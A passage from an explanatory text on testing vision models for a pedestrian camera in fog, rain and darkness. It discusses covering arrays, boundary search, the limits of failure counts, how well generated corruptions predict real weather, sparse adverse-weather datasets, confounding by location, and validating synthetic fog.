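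The main difficulty for the pedestrian camera is that a latent coordinate need not correspond to fog or rain, because the autoencoder learns whatever coordinates help it reconstruct its training pictures. Suppose fog and darkness vary independently and each follow a standard normal distribution. Then (fog + darkness)/√2 and (fog − darkness)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, so the autoencoder could learn either pair of coordinates. If it learns the mixed pair, a test set that covers every combination of their intervals can still miss combinations of fog and darkness.

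CIT4DNN treats the coordinates as interchangeable. Swapping columns in the covering array gives another valid covering array, and Dola and colleagues use this to produce more varied tests with little computation. If the columns were the pedestrian camera's named factors, the same swap would turn a level of fog into a level of light.

Conditions that occur together in the training data cause a second problem. If a crew recorded all its fog with a low sun, a single coordinate may control both, and the tester can't generate fog at noon. An autoencoder trained on those recordings is also unlikely to produce snow in hot weather, so the tester doesn't need a rule to exclude it. But it can't produce possible conditions that the crew never encountered either. "Rare" means rare in the training pictures, so if they contain no smoke, sampling farther from the centre won't produce it. A tester can still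 use latent combinations to add variety within a known condition, such as different streets and clothing in dense fog, and count the conditions separately.

### Searching for the boundary

A search can also look for the point at which the system begins to fail. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs where the system succeeds on one and fails on the other. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes a group of candidates at random and keeps the best:

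1. Copy an input that the system handles correctly and change one copy slightly.
2. Run the system on both copies and score how far each is from failure.
3. Prefer pairs that are close to the boundary, similar to each other and unlike the pairs found so far.
4. Change the preferred pairs again and repeat.
5. When one input in a pair succeeds and the other fails, store the pair, unless a better one nearby is already in the collection.

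For the pedestrian camera, the score could be the detector's confidence minus 0.5, the level at which it reports a pedestrian. A pair with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60 has scores of 0.2 and 0.1, with a product of 0.02. For confidences of 0.60 and 0.52, the product falls to 0.002, so the pair is closer to the boundary. For 0.52 and 0.47, the product is negative, so the two scores are on opposite sides of the boundary.

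Riccio and Tonella tried DeepJanus on digits and simulated roads, with a good and a deliberately poor version of each system. DeepJanus reshaped the strokes of the digits or the curves of the roads. People judged whether a digit was still recognisable, and a road was valid if its tightest bend met an American design guideline.

| System | Failing inputs examined | Valid among them |
|---|---|---|
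| Good digit classifier | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Poor digit classifier | 90 | 82 (91%) |
| Good lane-keeping system | 142 | 1 (1%) |
| Poor lane-keeping system | 229 | 56 (24%) |

The good lane-keeping system failed almost only on roads that violated the design guideline, and the one exception met it by less than half a foot. The poor system also failed on ordinary roads. This result is useful because it compares the boundary with what the system has to handle. However, the systems were easy to tell apart. The digit classifiers had accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%, and the poor lane-keeping system had learned from a single wavy road. Whether DeepJanus can distinguish two good systems remains open.

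Riccio and Tonella always simulated a clear day without fog, but the method could vary the weather instead of the road. It might find that the pedestrian camera detects a person at a visibility of 84 metres and misses the same person at 80. If the ODD requires a visibility of at least 100 metres, this boundary is outside it, but a boundary at 130 metres would be a defect. There may be several boundaries, since detectors in SenseWeather sometimes improved as the weather got worse, so it makes sense to collect varied pairs rather than stop at the first. The search still needs the rules about impossible combinations, or it may generate conditions such as snow at high temperatures.

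Novelty search rewards an input for causing behaviour unlike anything in the collection, whether or not that behaviour is closer to failure. Langford and Cheng at Michigan State University used it for Enki, a program that evolves adverse conditions for image-recognition networks and supplies the most varied cases for testing and retraining. For the pedestrian camera, such a search might return one missed pedestrian in fog, one ghost pedestrian in a reflection and one detection that flickers at dusk. A search for failures alone might return hundreds of versions of the first, which would teach a developer less. But novelty search doesn't account for how likely conditions are, so the unusual behaviour it finds may come from conditions that hardly ever occur.

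### Why the collected failures give no failure rate

DeepXplore produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements from 2,000 ordinary driving pictures, depending on the network. The program keeps altering a picture until a network gives a different answer, so the count mainly reflects how long it keeps trying. It doesn't show that the networks fail in nine out of ten changes of light. Suppose one pedestrian detector misses one person in 20 in fog and another misses one in 2,000. A search that stops after 500 failures will return 500 for each.

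The ratio of fog failures to rain failures in DeepTest's results also changes with *λ*, so it doesn't show which weather is more dangerous on the road. Fog caused 1.5 times as many failures as rain with *λ* = 1, six times as many with *λ* = 5, and 44 times as many with *λ* = 10.

Weighting, as in importance sampling, generally can't recover a failure rate from the results of these search programs, because it requires the probability that the search selected each input. That probability depends on every earlier result and is unknown. Subset simulation can give a rate because it records the share of cases it keeps at each stage.

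Comparing two versions of a model on the old version's failures is also biased. If developers test both versions on 500 pedestrians that the old one missed, the old one scores 0% by definition. A new version that is no better overall will probably detect some of them and appear to be an improvement. Tian and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retraining Epoch with about two thirds of their foggy and rainy pictures and testing both versions on the rest. The average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, though the test pictures came from the same drive and the same filters as the new training pictures.

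A tester can use a search to decide where to measure. If many of the failures it finds for the pedestrian camera combine fog, a wet lens and a low sun, the tester can draw a new random sample from that condition, without selecting for failures, and estimate the miss rate from it. The tester can then weight that rate by how often the condition really occurs and include it in the overall estimate.

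## How well generated degradation predicts performance in real weather

The pedestrian camera's testers can fill a test set with generated fog, but the camera will have to work in real fog. Experiments are needed to find out whether results in generated fog carry over to real fog, and the two sets of results can agree in several ways.

Results in generated fog can match results in real fog in three ways, each useful for a different purpose. If a model misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in both kinds of fog, the error rates match, so a tester could use generated fog to estimate how often the model fails in real fog. If a second model misses 30 in generated fog and 45 in real fog, its error rates differ, but the first model misses fewer in both, which is enough for choosing between them. Developers who want to repair a weakness need the model to miss the same pedestrians in both kinds of fog.

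Equal error rates don't guarantee that the failing cases match. If the first model's misses in the two kinds of fog were unrelated, only about 4 of the 20 would be the same pedestrians. The result would still match for 68 of the 100, because the model would detect another 64 in both. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

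With 15 shared misses, the results match for 90 pedestrians, and *κ* is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. To calculate *κ*, the tester needs the same pedestrians in both kinds of fog.

### The dispute of 2020

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were generated, including the ImageNet-C corruptions and adversarial attacks. Seven were sets of unaltered pictures, including ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

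Models that did better on the standard test set also did better on ImageNetV2, almost without exception. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

*ρ* = *a*₂ − *b*(*a*₁)

Here *a*₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set and *a*₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function *b* gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same *a*₁ usually reach on the new set. If ordinary models with 90% on the standard set usually score 78% on the new one, a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −2 percentage points.

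Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. The weak correlation for corruptions is good evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a measure of general robustness. But none of the seven natural test sets was about weather, and they acknowledge that a particular generated degradation might still predict performance on a particular real one.

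Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested how well generated blur predicts performance on real blur. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared ten networks' error rates on them with their error rates on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The table gives the error rates of four of the networks in per cent. AugMix and DeepAugment alter training pictures to make a network more robust.

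| Network | Generated blur | Real blur | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | 23.9 |
| with adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | 46.2 |
| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 22.5 |
| with AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 | 24.2 |

The rankings of all ten networks agreed well, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. General accuracy doesn't explain this result, because the network that did best on blur was slightly worse than plain ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs.

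Training ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment lowered its error rate by 20 percentage points on generated blur but by only 7 on real blur. The model made more errors on generated blur than on real blur without the two methods and fewer with them, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the difference. The two sets contain different photographs, so the failing cases can't be compared.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues compared generated corruptions with other kinds of natural change, while Hendrycks and colleagues compared generated blur with real blur. The second design is more relevant to the pedestrian camera, although its result for blur is not evidence that generated fog predicts performance in real fog.

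### Generated weather against recorded weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares model performance under synthetic corruptions and in real weather. The models assign a class to every pixel of a street image and were trained on Cityscapes. They were tested on Cityscapes images degraded with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a dataset of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on the two test sets.

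| Generated degradation | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first figure that researchers can use generated corruptions instead of photographing bad weather, but their results for fog and night contradict this. A correlation of 0.349 means that scores in generated fog account for only 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. Generated frost, which is a picture of frost laid over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than generated fog did. None of the 15 corruptions simulated rain.

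The poor results have plausible explanations. ImageNet-C's fog doesn't depend on distance, and its brightness operation lightens images, so it doesn't simulate night. A physical fog model might do better, but this experiment didn't include one. The estimates are also imprecise. The paper lists 26 models trained on Cityscapes, and even if the comparison included all of them, the 95% interval for the fog correlation would run from about −0.05 to 0.65.

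The overall figure of 0.759 may also largely reflect general accuracy, which Taori and colleagues controlled for and Agnihotri and colleagues did not. If scores on generated and real weather each had a correlation of 0.87 with the score in clear weather, and nothing else linked them, their correlation with each other would be 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76. The models' clear-weather ranking would then be at least as useful for predicting performance in real weather. Comparing effective robustness would show whether the generated weather adds any information.

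A tester cannot assume that a ranking of models under one degradation holds under another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, compares how strongly different degradations affect each model. Only eight of the 253 pairs of degradations had a correlation of 0.80 or more.

Training experiments provide indirect evidence, because a detector trained on generated fog should do better in real fog if the two are similar. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on generated fog did marginally worse in real fog than one trained on clear weather, and suggests that errors in the estimated distances may have contributed. For lidar, Hahner and colleagues reported that adding their simulated fog to the training data improved detection in real fog. Neither result settles whether generated fog is good enough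 for testing, since crude fog can improve training merely by adding variety, and a test can rank models correctly with fog that is useless for training.

### Few recordings of bad weather

Testing on real recordings seems to avoid these problems, but there are few recordings of bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the Foggy Driving dataset has only 101 real foggy pictures. Combinations of conditions are even rarer. In *DyRoNet*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) sorted the 113 video clips in the driving dataset Argoverse-HD by weather and time of day.

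| Set | Sunny day | Cloudy day | Rainy day | Sunny night | Cloudy night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 34 | 27 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation | 8 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only three clips show rain. A developer who uses the validation set to choose a model learns nothing about rain. The training set has no rain at night. Each clip has 400 to 900 frames, all from a single drive.

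Huang and colleagues conclude from the validation clips that detection is generally better by day than at night, but only one clip was filmed at night. One detector scored 18.0 on that clip, which is within its range of 16.2 to 60.0 on the nine clips they list as sunny and daytime. The data therefore can't show how much of the low night score is due to darkness. Detection also varied with the car's movement, and was best when the car stood still and worst when it turned. If crews drive more slowly in rain, a comparison of rainy and dry clips would mix the effects of weather and speed.

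A large set can also have thin cells once the tester divides it by object. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested five detectors on ACDC. Their fog pictures contain 2,134 cars and 238 people but only 23 buses, and the night pictures contain 22 trucks. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, calculate the sampling error within a group of similar conditions as

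Δ = *v* √(*γ*(1 − *γ*) / *n*)

where *γ* is the measured failure rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *v* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a detector missed half of the 23 buses, the margin of error would be ±20 percentage points. With 2,134 cars it would be ±2. Mahin and colleagues report that bad weather affected buses more than the other classes, but such small numbers are weak support for that in fog.

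The formula fails when the detector makes no mistakes, because Δ is then zero no matter how few cases were tested. A detector that found all 23 buses could still have a true miss rate of up to 12%.

### Weather or place?

Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on clear daytime pictures from BDD100K and measured how much lower the detectors scored on ACDC. The largest drop was 62.9%, at night. BDD100K comes from American roads and ACDC from Switzerland, so the streets, vehicles and cameras changed along with the weather and light. The design therefore does not isolate the loss "caused solely by environmental domain shift" (the change in weather and light), although they write that it does.

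A change of location can greatly increase the error rate. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to recognise types of shop in street pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico, then changed one property of the test pictures at a time. The error rate was 27.2% on pictures similar to the training set, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, 28.3% on pictures from the previous year and 56.7% on pictures from France. Shopfronts may vary more between countries than pedestrians do, but the result shows that a raw comparison between datasets isn't enough to attribute a loss of accuracy to weather.

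Testing the detectors in clear weather at the second place would separate the effect of fog from that of the change of place and camera. Suppose a detector scores 60 on American roads in clear weather, 45 on Swiss roads in clear weather and 36 on the same Swiss roads in fog. Between the first score and the last it loses 24 points, 15 from the change of place and camera and only 9 from the fog.

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) pairs pictures taken in fog, rain, snow or at night with pictures of the same places in normal conditions. The road, buildings and camera stay the same, but the traffic and pedestrians differ because the crew drove past at another time. The season may differ too, so a snowy street may also have bare trees. Matching works best for fixed objects, such as signs and traffic lights, because a tester can check whether a model fails on the same ones.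 ACDC treats fog, rain, snow and night as separate groups, so the dataset can't be used to measure the effect of fog at night.

### Fog and rain chambers

A weather chamber is a long hall where nozzles produce fog or rain while instruments measure visibility or rainfall. The tester can control nearly all the conditions and combine ones that seldom occur together outdoors. The same dummy can be recorded in the same spot, first in clear air and then at several fog densities. The tester can then add generated fog to the clear recording and check whether it causes failures in the same cases as the chamber fog, as well as similar error rates. With lidar, the tester can measure how many points from the dummy remain, how much weaker they are and how many false points the fog adds.

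The main drawback is that the chamber is short. If the dummy can stand no more than 25 metres away, the tester needs fog four times as dense to give it the same contrast as a pedestrian at 100 metres. The dummy still appears four times as tall as that pedestrian, so a detector might find the dummy but miss the pedestrian.

Artificial weather in a test chamber also differs from natural weather. Chamber fog may have droplets of a different size, which matters especially for lidar. Large raindrops fall at about 9 metres per second outdoors, but a drop released from rest 3 metres above the floor can't exceed 7.7 metres per second, so it leaves too short a streak in the image. Chambers also usually lack low sun, spray from lorries and crowds with umbrellas. Chamber tests can therefore show whether a program reproduces fog correctly, but not how well a model performs on a foggy street.

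### Adjusting recorded data

If the pedestrian camera's testers can't record the same place in both dry and rainy weather, they can try to remove the effect of place by calculation. They might need to do this if, for example, they filmed mostly in a well-lit town centre when it was dry and mostly in a dark suburb when it rained.

| Place | Pedestrians when dry | Missed | Pedestrians in rain | Missed |
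|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 800 | 4% | 200 | 6% |
| Suburb | 200 | 14% | 800 | 16% |
| Both | 1,000 | 6% | 1,000 | 14% |

In the totals, rain appears to raise the miss rate by 8 percentage points, but within each place the difference is only 2 points. To adjust the totals, the tester gives both kinds of weather the same mix of places, using the same arithmetic as for weighting by operating frequencies. With half of the pedestrians in each place, the adjusted miss rates are 9% when dry and 11% in rain.

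This removes only the effects of factors that the crew recorded. If the rainy drives were also later in the evening and nobody noted the time, part of the remaining 2 points may be due to darkness. Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Rain wets the lens, so comparing rainy and dry pictures taken with equally wet lenses would leave out that part of rain's effect and measure only the effect of rain in the air.

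Adjustment can't recover the miss rate for a combination of conditions that nobody recorded. If the crew never filmed rain in the centre, a regression will still produce a miss rate for it, usually by assuming that rain raises the miss rate as much there as in the suburb. The data contain no evidence for or against this assumption. In the earlier example of a wet lens and a low sun, an additive regression would predict a miss rate of 16% for the two together, but the real rate was 40%. Only recordings of the missing combination, or a good reproduction of it, would reveal the error.

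### Validating the camera's generated fog

Generated and recorded data have complementary weaknesses, so a tester can use a small number of careful recordings to check the generator, then use the generator where recordings are missing. For the pedestrian camera and fog, the check could have these steps:

1. Record people or dummies at fixed distances on one road, in clear air and in fog, with the same camera and similar daylight. Measure the visibility during each recording.
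2. Make a second clear recording on another day. The differences between the two clear recordings show how much a model's output varies without any fog.
3. Add fog to the first clear recording at the measured visibility. Don't adjust the fog until the results match, or do so at one site and test at another.
4. Run several models on the real and the generated fog. Compare their miss rates at each distance, their ranking and the pedestrians they miss.
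5. Repeat at other visibilities and sites.

The fourth step is necessary because a convincing picture may not affect a model the way real fog does. *CrowdCC* adjusted its generated rain and snow until two visual properties of each were within the usual range for real pictures, but the paper states that this does not check whether the models' rankings carry over to real weather. ImageNet-C's snow looks different from real snow, yet it best predicted the models' scores in real snow. Automatic quality scores are no substitute for running the models either, because they predicted classifiers' accuracy poorly in Drenkow and Unberath's tests.

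The tester should also decide beforehand how close the miss rates have to be. If a model misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in generated fog and 26 of another 100 in real fog, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. A standard test would find no significant difference, but the true difference could be 18 points. To narrow the margin to 5 points at miss rates around 20%, the tester needs about 490 pedestrians in each kind of fog, or fewer if both sets show the same people.

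The results for two models might look like this, with invented miss rates in per cent:

| Visibility | Model A, real | Model A, generated | Model B, real | Model B, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 8 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 m | 21 | 19 | 26 | 24 |
| 50 m | 55 | 38 | 49 | 45 |

Between 100 and 200 metres, the miss rates in generated and real fog differ by no more than 2 points, and the models rank the same. At 50 metres, generated fog makes model A look much better than it is and reverses the ranking. The tester could report that, for this camera and these two models, results in generated fog match those in real daytime fog at visibilities of 100 to 200 metres. An average over all three rows would hide the failure at 50 metres. Agreement at 100 metres is also weak evidence of agreement at 50, since detectors' scores in SenseWeather didn't fall steadily as the weather got worse.

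Agreement between generated and real results for fog alone doesn't validate fog combined with a wet lens, because the generator may apply the two in the wrong order or leave out an effect that appears only when both are present. Testers use a generator because they can't record all 72 possible conditions, but they can check each degradation separately and then record the few combinations that produced the most failures in the generated tests.
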